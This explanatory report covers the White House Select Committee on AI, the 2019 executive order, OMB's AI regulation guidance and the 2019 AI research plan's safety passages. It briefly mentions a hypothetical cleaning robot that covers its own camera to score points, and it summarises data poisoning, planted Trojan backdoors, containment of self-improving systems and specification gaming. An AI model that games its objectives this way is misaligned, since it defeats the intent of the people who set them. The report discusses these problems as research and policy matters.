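# The White House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Trump's first term, 2018–2020

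## What was the Select Committee on AI, and who ran it?

The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was a group of senior US research officials who coordinated the federal government's work on artificial intelligence (AI) during Donald Trump's first term. The White House announced it on 10 May 2018, at a summit with companies and universities. Three bodies shared the chair: the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president in those fields; the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, mostly at universities; and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon.

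The committee belonged to the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level council that coordinates science policy across the government. The NSTC dates from 1993, and the White House says the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) runs it in practice. From February 2019 the committee also coordinated the American AI Initiative, the federal AI strategy Trump created by Executive Order 13859. In June 2019 it issued a new edition of the government's plan for AI research (the 2019 plan).

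### Federal AI policy in early 2018

The Trump administration inherited most of its AI policy. In 2016 the Obama White House published the first National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which set seven priorities for federal research spending. It also released a broader report on AI policy, which Tech Policy Press' *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI* credits to OSTP and an NSTC subcommittee on machine learning. That subcommittee continued under Trump and later worked for the Select Committee.

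OSTP had few political appointees, and it had no Senate-confirmed director until January 2019. Michael Kratsios, the deputy assistant to the president for technology policy, ran the office in the meantime, and Nextgov's *White House Announces Select Committee of Federal AI Experts* described him as its "current head". AIwire's *U.S. Forms AI Brain Trust* (2018) reported that people outside government were asking for a formal national strategy while China and other countries put billions into AI research. Kratsios later said that his office had proposed the committee early in 2018 and that the agencies had backed the idea.

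The summit on 10 May, "Artificial Intelligence for American Industry", brought together more than 100 senior officials, academics, heads of industrial laboratories and executives of companies that use AI, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018). Vanian (2018), in *White House to Create Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, listed Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies. Participants attended two rounds of breakout sessions. One round covered research, the workforce and regulatory barriers, and the other covered specific industries: food and agriculture, energy and manufacturing, finance, healthcare, and transport and logistics.

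OSTP drew four takeaways from the discussions:

- Government, companies and universities should form stronger partnerships to speed up AI research.
- Workers would need new skills, from school science through apprenticeships to retraining, because many existing jobs would change or disappear.
- Government should remove barriers to innovation, since heavy regulation would only push it overseas.
- Companies in each industry were already finding valuable uses for AI and should share them.

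The only possible harm from AI that any of the four covered was job loss. Kratsios announced the Select Committee in his speech to the summit, and he spent much of that speech arguing against early regulation.

### What the charter allowed

The National Science and Technology Council set up the committee by a three-page charter. Its purpose was to make federal AI research more effective and productive, across a field that ran from robotics and computer vision to biometric identification. The charter gave it five functions:

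1. Help departments and agencies to plan AI research together and keep one another informed.
2. Identify shared priorities, including research critical to national security, and recommend options for the administration's research agenda.
3. Encourage agency programs, and partnerships with universities and companies, that would support competitiveness, growth and jobs.
4. Look for ways to improve federal datasets and to open federal data and computing power to outside researchers.
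5. Coordinate with other NSTC committees and help the documents of its working groups through NSTC clearance.

The committee advised and coordinated agencies, but it had no budget of its own and no power to regulate. Each agency still controlled its own money, and regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration still controlled their own rules. An agency that disagreed with a recommendation could in principle ignore it.

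What influence the committee had came from its membership. Besides the heads of NSF and DARPA, the members were:

- the under secretary of commerce who directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that develops measurements and technical standards;
- the under secretary of defense for research and engineering;
- the under secretary of energy for science;
- the director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies.

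The White House members were OSTP, the National Security Council and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget and instructs agencies on regulation. OMB had two seats, one for the office of the government's chief information officer. The committee's members could therefore often carry out what they agreed, or at least request the money for it. No agency whose main job is regulation had a guaranteed seat, although the co-chairs could invite other departments to send someone.

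Companies had no seats on the committee, but it could take "ad hoc advice" from private groups within the limits of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs how the government uses outside advisers. The charter was set to expire on 31 December 2020.

### How work passed down

Officials at the level of agency director meet rarely and do not draft reports. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) describes a structure of three tiers:

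- **Direction.** The Select Committee, made up of agency heads and under secretaries, set priorities.
- **Implementation.** The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, made up of the agencies' AI leaders and administrators, carried out the committee's instructions and maintained the national research plan.
- **Technical expertise.** An interagency working group of research program managers coordinated individual programs and added up what the government spent on AI research. It sat within the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program, through which agencies coordinate their computing research, and it reported to the subcommittee.

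The 2019 plan presents this structure as a way to carry out the 2016 plan's recommendation that agencies look for research opportunities together. By that account, the committee was more a way to implement Obama-era policy than a break from it.

The committee first met in June 2018. OSTP's summit report had already described the machine learning subcommittee as an existing body in May, so Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018) can't be quite right that the members "established" it at the June meeting. More likely, the meeting gave it new leaders and a new job as the committee's operating arm. The new leaders were Jim Kurose of OSTP, Erwin Gianchandani of NSF, Charles Romine of NIST and Stephen Binkley of the Energy Department.

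The second meeting, on 30 November 2018, is the clearest example of how the tiers worked. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018) records that officials began by reporting on their own programs: DARPA's AI Next campaign, a multiyear research investment; the Energy Department's Summit and Sierra, then the world's two fastest supercomputers; a new NSF scheme to give researchers access to commercial cloud computing; and the Transportation Department's new guidance on automated vehicles.

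The members then turned to the research plan. They had a summary of comments the public had sent in that autumn, and they discussed how to use them and how to track whether agencies followed the plan. They gave instructions to the subcommittee and the working group, which drafted the new plan and a tracking method. The finished plan came out seven months later under the Select Committee's name, with a covering letter from Kratsios.

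The Select Committee also issued a report on cloud computing in 2020, written by eight officials from seven agencies and offices. Three of its four recommendations were for the subcommittee to set up task forces within 90 days.

### Who held the chairs

The charter assigned the chairs to institutions, not to named people, so it is unclear from the charter who held OSTP's seat after Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist from the University of Oklahoma, became the office's director in January 2019. He outranked Kratsios there and might have been expected to take over the seat.

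Kratsios co-chaired the Select Committee after Droegemeier's arrival. He signed the covering letter of the 2019 plan on 21 June 2019, about five months after Droegemeier arrived. The White House's undated roster of National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) committees lists Droegemeier as co-chair of the committees on science, science education and the research enterprise, and Kratsios as co-chair of the Select Committee. The best evidence is the NSTC's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020), which lists Droegemeier as chair of the NSTC, the committee's parent body, and Kratsios, by then US chief technology officer, as co-chair of the Select Committee.

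| Period | OSTP | NSF | DARPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 – January 2020 | Michael Kratsios | France Córdova | Steven Walker |
| January – March 2020 | Michael Kratsios | France Córdova | Peter Highnam (acting) |
| April – June 2020 | Michael Kratsios | Kelvin Droegemeier (acting) | Peter Highnam (acting) |
| June – September 2020 | Michael Kratsios | Sethuraman Panchanathan | Peter Highnam (acting) |
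| September 2020 – January 2021 | Michael Kratsios | Sethuraman Panchanathan | Victoria Coleman |

Committee documents list all three co-chairs in May 2018, November 2018 and November 2020. The rows in between are based on changes of leadership at NSF and DARPA, since the head of each agency was entitled to its co-chair seat. When Córdova's term at NSF ended in March 2020, Droegemeier served as acting director for about three months while still running OSTP, which entitled him to NSF's seat. It is unclear whether he used it, because the White House roster doesn't name the NSF director.

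Walker signed the charter as DARPA's director in May 2018, and both Defense One's report in June and OSTP's update in November identify him as director. Nextgov listed Peter Highnam as director that May, but Highnam was then Walker's deputy. Highnam became acting director when Walker left in January 2020, which probably explains why the roster lists him as co-chair.

Kratsios was the only co-chair to serve throughout. From July 2020 he was also acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering, a post with its own seat on the committee and authority over DARPA.

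### The dispute over public access

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington nonprofit that campaigns on privacy, complained that the public could attend neither the May summit nor the committee's first meeting (*White House Organizes Secret Meeting on Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). EPIC filed a Freedom of Information Act request for records and asked the House Science Committee to make sure that the Select Committee's work was open.

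On 4 July 2018 EPIC and the American Association for the Advancement of Science led a joint letter to OSTP. Six organizations and more than 80 individuals signed it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Groups Not Happy With White House AI Summit, Want RFI*. The signatories said the words "accountability", "transparency", "ethics" and "fairness" were missing from the summit report. That is correct, though the report mentions public trust in AI a couple of times. They wanted OSTP to invite public comment on questions such as what harms AI could cause, whether existing law was adequate and how companies and agencies could be more open about their use of AI.

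EPIC's request for records produced some emails from NSF. In one, EPIC (2018) reported, Kratsios wrote that the summit had been "well received by industry and academia". EPIC noted that he did not mention the absence of the public. (EPIC put the first meeting in May. The official date is June.)

EPIC had a weak legal case. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires advisory bodies to meet in public, but it exempts groups made up entirely of federal employees, such as the Select Committee. Closed meetings are normal for NSTC committees. The stronger complaint was that large companies had attended the 10 May meeting, while civil society groups had no comparable access.

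The closest the government came to responding was in September 2018, when officials asked on the committee's behalf for public comment on the 2016 research plan. They received nearly 50 responses, which the government published online. This was only part of what the letter had asked for, because their request covered research priorities and not law or regulation. OSTP's November update discusses the comments but doesn't mention the letter, so it is hard to know whether the letter had any effect.

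### After 2020

The Select Committee continued beyond its charter's end date of 31 December 2020. On 1 January 2021, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress passed over Trump's veto. The U.S. Code's *Coordination by Interagency Committee* requires the director of OSTP to "establish or designate" an interagency committee on AI through the NSTC. Congress did not name the Select Committee, but the White House announced that month that it would be "expanded and made permanent" as the body that the Act required.

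The Act changed who chairs the committee. The OSTP director now holds one chair, so a deputy in Kratsios's old position would no longer qualify. The other chair rotates each year among the Commerce Department, NSF and the Energy Department, and the OSTP director picks the representative. NSF therefore lost its permanent chair, and DARPA no longer has one.

The committee also gained duties. It must write a strategic plan with goals and metrics, update it at least every three years, propose a coordinated AI research budget to OMB and report to Congress annually. It still cannot spend money or make rules. Congress also created a supporting office within OSTP, with Lynne Parker, the deputy US chief technology officer, as founding director, according to ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021). The office must regularly consult the public, including civil rights and disability groups, and a separate advisory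 committee must include members from civil society. Both provisions partly address EPIC's complaint.

The structure continued into the Biden administration. The machine learning subcommittee still reported to the Select Committee in July 2022, according to the National Science and Technology Council (2022).

It is unclear whether the Select Committee still meets in Trump's second term. The 2020 Act remains in force, and in January 2026 the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) set out plans to consider reauthorizing it. Kratsios has been director of OSTP since March 2025, so by statute he would be a co-chair again. But the main AI policy work of 2025 took place outside the committee. Trump's order of January 2025 assigned a new AI action plan to three presidential advisers, including the science adviser, and OSTP led the drafting. In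 its account of Trump's first-term AI record, OSTP's *Trump Administration Science & Technology Highlights* (2026) credits the 2019 order and the research institutes but omits the committee. OSTP's website still listed the NSTC in autumn 2026.

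## What did the 2019 executive order require, and how much was done?

Trump signed Executive Order 13859, the basis of the American AI Initiative, on 11 February 2019, nine months after the White House summit. Officials produced most of the reports the order required, usually late, but individual agencies did much less of the work it assigned them.

The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), sets out five principles. The United States should:

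- drive technological breakthroughs;
- develop technical standards and reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI;
- train workers to develop and use AI;
- foster public trust and protect civil liberties and privacy;
- open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology from rivals.

The order set six objectives for agencies: to invest in research, open up federal data and computing power, reduce barriers to the use of AI, support standards that make systems harder to attack, educate researchers and workers, and protect the American lead from foreign adversaries. The last objective had its own action plan, which was due within 120 days and could be classified. The president's national security adviser was in charge of that plan, and the Select Committee had no stated role in it.

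The order mentions safety several times, mostly as a condition on something else, such as deploying AI or releasing federal data. It assigns no agency to research what might make an AI system unsafe.

### The committee's new powers

The committee's charter had let it advise agencies. The order also let the committee's co-chairs designate "implementing agencies", which had to pursue the six objectives. They could choose agencies that did basic AI research, developed or used AI, gave educational grants, or regulated AI.

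This power was limited. Many of the duties were qualified by phrases like "as appropriate", and the order set no penalty for neglecting them. It also stated that it gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. The co-chairs did not have to publish their list of implementing agencies, which made it harder for outsiders to tell which agencies were failing to comply.

The committee also had work of its own:

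- It owed the president a report on how federally funded AI researchers could make better use of cloud computing.
- It owed advice on AI education to the NSTC's committee on science education.
- It was to help OMB find out what stopped researchers from using federal data.
- It was to lend technical expertise to two other White House councils, one on federal technology and one on the workforce.
- Its co-chairs were to receive yearly plans from agencies on how they would favor AI in fellowships and training programs.

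### A definition that doesn't define AI

The order defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI" and lists kinds of spending that count, such as research on core techniques, prototypes, datasets and standards. This definition is circular, because a reader must already know what AI is to know which investments it covers.

The definition makes some sense as an accounting rule, because it required budget officers to count supporting infrastructure as well as algorithms. But it gave them no way to decide whether something such as an ordinary statistical model was AI. It also fits badly with the order's section on regulation, which concerned private companies' products, since those are mostly not federal investments.

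Congress had already put a usable definition of AI into the defense authorization act of August 2018, and OMB later adopted it for its guidance on regulation. The definition has five alternative parts, one of which covers systems that learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. NIST wrote a different definition for its standards plan. The U.S. Code (2024) now has another, from the 2020 Act, which defines AI as a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives.

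### What arrived, and when

| Deliverable | Responsible | Due | Delivered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice asking the public what federal data AI researchers need | OMB | 12 May 2019 | 10 July 2019 | About two months late |
| Advice on AI education | Select Committee | 12 May 2019 | Unclear | The order did not require publication |
| Plan for AI technical standards | NIST | 10 August 2019 | 9 August 2019 | One day early |
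| Report on cloud computing | Select Committee | 10 August 2019 | 17 November 2020 | 15 months late |
| Memorandum on regulating AI | OMB | 10 August 2019 | Draft January 2020; final 17 November 2020 | 15 months late |

The delay to the data notice mattered because it left agencies little time to use the public's answers. In *Identifying Priority Access or Quality Improvements for Federal Data and Models* (2019), OMB asked which datasets had technical problems, which had restrictions on use and which were closed to the public. People had 30 days to answer, until 9 August. The order gave agencies until 10 August to consider how to improve the data that researchers wanted, so an agency that met the deadline would have had one day to read the answers.

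NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) was the only one of the five that clearly met its deadline. The agency announced the plan on 12 August, according to *NIST's Plan for Federal AI Standards Points to Industry Involvement* (2019), a newsletter article from the law firm Wiley. The plan covers nine areas in which AI needs standards, including safety, risk management, performance testing and trustworthiness. NIST used "trustworthiness" to mean qualities such as accuracy, reliability, security and explainability.

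NIST staff wrote that the ability to analyze AI systems' decisions and gauge their trustworthiness was "limited". They were also unsure whether the science was ready for standards on ethical and social questions. Writing a standard too early can lock in a poor method, but waiting until companies have built around something else can make it fail. NIST therefore recommended research on how to measure trustworthiness alongside work on the standards. It also recommended better coordination among agencies, more partnerships with companies and universities, and more work with like-minded countries. All of this would contribute to voluntary standards, which in the United States come mostly from private bodies.

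The committee's own main deliverable was the cloud report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources* (2020). According to the report, researchers could get computing power quickly from commercial providers, but each provider's system worked differently and many researchers had no training in using these systems. The committee recommended pilot projects, training, common methods for logging in, and ways to move AI software between providers without rewriting it.

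These recommendations were not very ambitious. Seven agencies had already started pilots of the kind the committee recommended, and the task forces for the other three recommendations were not due until mid-February 2021, after Trump had left office. The most consequential idea was probably a passing remark that the pilots could show whether a "National Research Cloud" for AI was feasible. The work continued under the next president, and in July 2022 the National Science and Technology Council published a follow-up on what agencies had learned.

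### OMB's guidance on regulation

The memorandum on regulation had the widest potential reach of anything the order produced, because it applied to how every federal agency regulated private AI. It did not cover the government's own use of AI. In January 2020, OMB published a draft by Russell Vought, then its acting director, titled *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020). OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) followed in the Federal Register on 13 January. Vought (2020) issued the final version, M-21-06, on 17 November, two weeks after the presidential election.

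Both versions have the same ten principles. In the final version they are roughly these:

1. Public trust: regulation should promote reliable and trustworthy AI, because people won't adopt technology they distrust.
2. Public participation: agencies must let the public contribute at every stage of rulemaking, as far as is feasible.
3. Scientific integrity: agencies should use good evidence and be open about an application's strengths, weaknesses and biases.
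4. Risk assessment: agencies should decide which risks are acceptable, and need not reduce every foreseeable one.
5. Benefits and costs: agencies should compare AI with whatever it would replace, and consider who gains and who loses.
6. Flexibility: rules should set standards of performance and avoid dictating technical designs.
7. Fairness: agencies should consider whether an application would increase or reduce unlawful discrimination.
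8. Disclosure: agencies may require companies to tell people when they are using AI, but should first check whether existing law is enough.
9. Safety and security: agencies should encourage developers to consider safety from design through to operation, and to guard against attack and misuse.
10. Coordination: agencies should share their experience and comment on one another's significant rules.

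Vought told agencies to identify a specific problem, such as a market failure or a threat to privacy, before writing new rules. An agency should then check whether existing federal, state or local law, or action by companies, already deals with the problem. If not, it should consider guidance for an industry, pilot programs that exempt companies from some rules, and voluntary standards or frameworks. After considering these alternatives to regulation, it should compare possible rules by their costs and benefits, in money where possible. If a uniform national standard isn't essential, the agency should consider doing nothing. Where state laws conflict or overlap in ways that prevent a national market, it may in some circumstances use its authority against them.

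**How to treat risk.** The central idea is to compare the risks of AI with those of the status quo. Suppose that software for reading scans misses four tumors in a hundred and radiologists miss six. A regulator who demanded near-perfect software would leave patients with the worse option. Vought wanted agencies to avoid this, and the final memorandum adds that rules should presumably permit an application that reduces existing risk. Agencies should also ask whether the software makes different kinds of errors from the people it replaces, which is a sensible check on the overall error rates.

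This works well when AI takes over a job whose failure rate is known, but less well when AI does something new and there is no earlier record to compare it with. For those cases, Vought asked agencies to evaluate the risks and costs of *not* using the system. That seems to leave out the risks of using it, although agencies still had to weigh ordinary costs and benefits under the other principles.

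The memorandum mentions a problem close to value alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. Its technical appendix warns that an AI application's pursuit of its defined goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent", which could harm safety or civil rights. For higher-risk applications, agencies should consider backup systems, ways to detect failures and "capability control methods" for when a system goes wrong. These were unusual topics for a budget office to raise in 2020, but the guidance on them is short, and agencies only had to consider it.

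The January draft explicitly excluded "strong" or "general" AI, including systems that could match people across many fields or improve their own general abilities, and called such applications "more theoretical". The final version dropped that exclusion without explanation but kept the focus on "narrow" AI, which does specialized tasks. The deletion probably made little practical difference, because agencies still had no instruction to plan for general AI.

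Vought also added public health, safety and security to the risks that agencies should assess, and acknowledged that narrow, evidence-based rules could help American companies compete. He named independent regulatory agencies among the recipients. But he also added that rules should not impose mandates that would harm innovation, and changed "should" to "must" in the passage favoring voluntary standards.

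Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the guidance reasoned and its scope reasonable, but found "real causes for concern" about its long-term effect on AI regulation. The guidance does heavily emphasize the risks of regulating too much. Agencies had to justify a new rule at several stages but had little to explain if they did nothing.

The agency plans could have corrected some of this. Each implementing agency with regulatory powers had to list its legal authority over AI, the information it already collected from companies, its priority uses of AI, the existing rules that held AI back and any new rules it planned. The final memorandum required agencies to post these plans online, which the draft had not. The plans were not due until 17 May 2021, and *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, another article from Wiley, noted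 that this pushed the planning into a new administration.

### Did the order bring any money?

Critics complained, correctly, that the order contained no new funding. It directed the heads of research agencies to "budget an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate for this prioritization", but it named no sum, and everything in it was "subject to the availability of appropriations". Only Congress can appropriate money, so an executive order could have done little more than set priorities and request funding.

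The order added a requirement that agencies report each year which programs their AI priority covered and how much they expected to spend on them. In September 2019 the government published its first total for civilian AI research, a request of about $970 million for fiscal year 2020. In February 2020, OSTP's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) reported that Trump wanted to double civilian AI research spending over two years. The same budget proposal would have cut NSF's total funding by more than 6 percent, so AI would have grown partly at the expense of other science, but Congress did not enact the cut.

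Civilian AI research budgets rose from about $560 million in fiscal 2018 to $1.1 billion in 2019, $1.4 billion in 2020 and $1.5 billion in 2021, according to later government counts. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the order. The largest proportional increase came in fiscal 2019, which had begun four months before Trump signed the order. Some of the growth may also be relabeling, since agencies had a new reason to describe existing work as AI and wide discretion over what fit the definition.

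The clearest new program was NSF's National AI Research Institutes. In August 2020 the government announced the first seven, five funded by NSF and two by the Agriculture Department. Each was to receive about $20 million over five years, for a total of about $140 million. Their subjects included the foundations of machine learning, physics, chemistry, education, farming and trustworthy AI for weather forecasting. The order hadn't called for the institutes, although they fit its first objective. At about $28 million a year, they were a small part of the total.

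### How far agencies complied

The most systematic check of whether officials met the requirements is Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho. They went line by line through the 2019 order, a December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020, and found 45 requirements. They looked for public evidence that officials had carried out each one, and could verify fewer than 40 percent.

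Compliance was worse for the regulatory plans, which 88 percent of the agencies examined had not published. The final memorandum required agencies to publish their plans, so an agency that had only sent its plan to OMB would still not have complied.

The 40 percent figure covers three sets of requirements, two of which dated from Trump's last weeks in office and fell mostly to the Biden administration. Some work may also have happened without leaving a public record. The figure is better read as evidence of how little the White House could do to make agencies follow through, under either president, than as a measure of the Select Committee, whose cloud report did eventually appear.

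The 2019 order is probably still in force in 2026. Biden left it in place, and Trump's January 2025 order replacing Biden's AI policy did not revoke it. It is less clear whether M-21-06 still applies. I know of no formal withdrawal, but there is little sign that officials still rely on the plans it required. In September 2025, OSTP (2025) asked businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, much the same question that agencies were supposed to have answered by May 2021.

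## What did the 2019 research plan say about AI safety?

The 2019 plan described AI safety as an important, unsolved research problem. But its passage on long-term safety, about AI systems that rewrite themselves, came word for word from the Obama administration's October 2016 plan. The Select Committee's 2019 additions were mostly about trust and attacks on AI systems.

### How officials made the plan

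The administration told the committee in August 2018 to update the 2016 plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2018), published on 26 September, asked whether officials should revise the plan and which aims they should add, remove or change. People had a month to reply in at most ten pages.

NITRD, the computing research program that ran the consultation, posted 46 responses from medical associations, universities, nonprofits, a few individuals, and companies such as Microsoft and IBM. Agencies that perform or fund AI research made their own assessments. The plan mostly reports the two sets of views together, so it's often hard to tell which ideas came from the public.

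There is a useful summary of the responses in NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), which EPIC obtained through a freedom of information request. (NSCAI was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that Congress created in 2018.) The common themes included biased data, better datasets, the workforce, ethics and government obstacles to development. Safety research isn't on the list of main themes, but some respondents raised it or something close to it:

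- OpenAI asked the government to prioritize investment in AI safety research.
- The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, wanted better technical safety measures and limits on the speed and scale of AI.
- EPIC wanted an obligation to shut down any AI system that people could no longer control.
- MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, wanted the plan to set specific outcomes, each with a lead agency, and wanted the Select Committee to track progress on them.

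The committee didn't take up MITRE's idea. Kratsios wrote in the covering letter that the plan "does not define specific research agendas" for agencies, so no agency had to deliver any particular safety research.

EPIC's proposal was outside the scope of the plan, which covers only research and, by design, recommends no regulation. The plan's lack of safety rules is therefore not evidence that the committee opposed them.

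### The eight strategies

1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop effective ways for people and AI to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing AI.
6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks.
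7. Better understand what workforce AI research needs.
8. Expand partnerships between government, companies, universities and others.

Only the eighth strategy is new. Many respondents had asked the government to work more closely with companies, and none had asked it to drop any of the original seven strategies. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, had proposed a different eighth strategy, on legal and regulatory barriers. MeriTalk's *National AI R&D Plan Update Introduces New Focus on Public-Private Collabs* (2019) correctly reported that the update "largely maintains" the 2016 plan.

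### Old text and new text

The 2019 plan reprints the 2016 text of the first seven strategies in full, with new material in a shaded box at the top of each. The committee warned that some details in the 2016 text might be out of date.

EPIC's *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019) attributes to the 2019 plan a line from the 2016 plan about designing AI to be "inherently just, fair, transparent, and accountable."

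The older text of Strategy 3, on ethics, calls for researchers to build systems that verifiably conform to laws, social norms and ethics. It outlines several designs, including one in which a second AI program monitors the first and judges whether its actions are legal and ethical. The 2019 box is less specific. It describes a growing recognition that AI must be "trustworthy" and calls for more research on transparency and explainability, with help from lawyers, philosophers and social scientists.

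The difference matters more in Strategy 4, on safety and security. The text of the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 plan gives four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe:

- They work in environments too complex to test exhaustively.
- They may keep learning after release, which makes their behavior hard to predict.
- People interact with them in varied ways.
- Their programmed goals may not match what the programmer intended.

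The 2016 plan calls the last of these "goal misspecification". For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no dirt might cover its own camera.

The section ends with two sentences under the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". They raise the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. If each change made the software better at making the next one, its abilities could grow quickly, and its goals might change along the way. The passage calls for four kinds of research:

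- **Self-monitoring**: building systems that check whether their behavior still fits their designers' original goals.
- **Confinement**: preventing the release of a system while people are still evaluating it.
- **Value learning**: having a system infer what its users value or intend, so that programmers don't have to write it all down.
- **Resistant values**: giving a system a set of values that provably survives even if the system rewrites itself.

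This was a fairly good short list of the problems that specialists in long-term AI safety were working on in 2016. A footnote in the same section cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence.

The passage may owe something to the people involved. The task force behind the 2016 plan had two chairs, Lynne Parker of NSF and Jason Matheny, who directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency (IARPA) and had earlier written about the risk of human extinction. OSTP had also asked the public for comments on AI that summer. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects replies that dealt with safety and long-term outcomes. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on those questions.)

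### What the committee added in 2019

The 2019 box in Strategy 4 describes three ways in which AI systems can fail: they may do, learn or reveal something they shouldn't. It gives one example of each:

- **Adversarial examples** make a system do the wrong thing. An attacker alters an input slightly, perhaps with a few stickers on a stop sign, and the system misreads it.
- **Data poisoning** makes a system learn the wrong thing, because an attacker has corrupted the data used to train it.
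- **Model inversion** makes a system reveal the wrong thing. An attacker studies its outputs to reconstruct private information from the training data, such as a person's face.

The 2016 plan had already mentioned contaminated training data and subtly altered objects, so only model inversion was wholly new. The bigger change was in emphasis, because the 2019 plan put attacks first.

The National Science and Technology Council wrote that technical solutions to AI safety problems "remain elusive" and that more capable systems would probably be more complex and so harder to verify. The committee also thought the phrase "safety by design" could mislead people into leaving safety to designers, when it also needs attention during testing, deployment and monitoring.

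In the new sentence most relevant to long-term safety, the committee called for methods to make "the creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI" safe. It wanted these methods to keep pace with AI's capability, and it wanted new ways to test "increasingly powerful systems". It also wanted human designers' goals to define what counts as a safe objective, which is close to value alignment.

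The plan doesn't define "containment", which could mean limiting the damage from a faulty product or keeping a very capable system under human control. The 2016 passage on confinement two pages later makes the second reading plausible, but the box doesn't mention self-improving AI.

### How much does keeping the old passage show?

Not very much.

 

The committee kept the first seven strategies with only minor edits, so it never had to decide whether to keep this particular passage. Members could have kept it without reading it or believing that AI might one day rewrite itself.

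Still, the committee put its name to the passage, and the plan describes the 2016 material as "observations and context that remain important today". Officials who thought the idea was absurd or embarrassing could have cut it. This suggests that the committee tolerated official concern about long-term safety, but not that it shared the concern.

There is reason to doubt that the committee was seriously worried about general-purpose AI with the flexibility of human intelligence. The 2019 box in Strategy 1 calls such AI a "long-term goal" of federal research, and the new text on safety, the obvious place to discuss such a worry, doesn't mention these systems by name.

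### The programs behind the plan

The plan lists recent programs as evidence that agencies were acting on each strategy. These lists describe aims but give no budgets. The main research programs relevant to safety and trust were:

- **AI Next** (DARPA, September 2018). This was a broad campaign of new and existing programs, which DARPA put at more than $2 billion. It covered reliability, security and explainability, but also efficiency and common-sense reasoning, so only part of the money was for anything like safety.
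- **Explainable AI** (DARPA). Researchers tried to build systems that could explain their decisions without losing much accuracy. The program ended in 2021. Its managers reported that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations helped people perform better only when the task was hard enough.
- **Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception**, or GARD (DARPA, February 2019). This program worked on defenses against attacks that fool AI systems. Its researchers released free software for testing such defenses.
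- **Trojans in Artificial Intelligence**, or TrojAI (IARPA, December 2018). A "Trojan" is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model and that a particular trigger sets off. NIST tested the teams' detection software on collections of models, some of them with planted Trojans.
- **Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems**, or SAILS (IARPA, December 2018). This program aimed to stop attackers from extracting private information from trained models.
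- **Fairness in AI** (NSF and Amazon, 2019). The two planned to spend up to $10 million each over three years on university research into bias, transparency, accountability and related subjects.

These programs dealt with attackers, opaque decisions and unfair results. None had long-term safety as its stated aim, and none was set up to study goal misspecification, value learning or self-improving systems. Individual grants may have touched on those subjects, since NSF funds a lot of basic AI research outside its named programs.

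TrojAI and Explainable AI had side benefits for long-term safety. TrojAI was probably the most relevant program, because finding a hidden behavior that an attacker has planted is similar in some ways to finding out whether a model behaves well only during testing. Explainable AI also had some relevance, since people who can see why a system made a decision are more likely to notice that it has the wrong goal.

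The plan's other evidence for Strategy 4 is government policy rather than research. It cites the Transportation Department's guidance on automated vehicles, under which fourteen companies had published voluntary safety assessments by May 2019, and a Pentagon commitment to lead in "military ethics and AI safety".

### What later plans did with the passage

OSTP asked for comments on another update in early 2022. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2022), a think tank, supported all eight strategies but suggested changes to seven of them. *Recommendations to OSTP*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, made 15 recommendations. The first, which directly challenged the goal in Strategy 1, was to be cautious about long-term research that could produce "general purpose" or "human-like" AI.

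The Select Committee, by then under Biden, issued the next edition in May 2023. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) replaced the 2016 passage with a new paragraph on long-term risks. It names "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through self-modifying AI or by other means. It also names specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task people wanted, much as the cleaning robot does.

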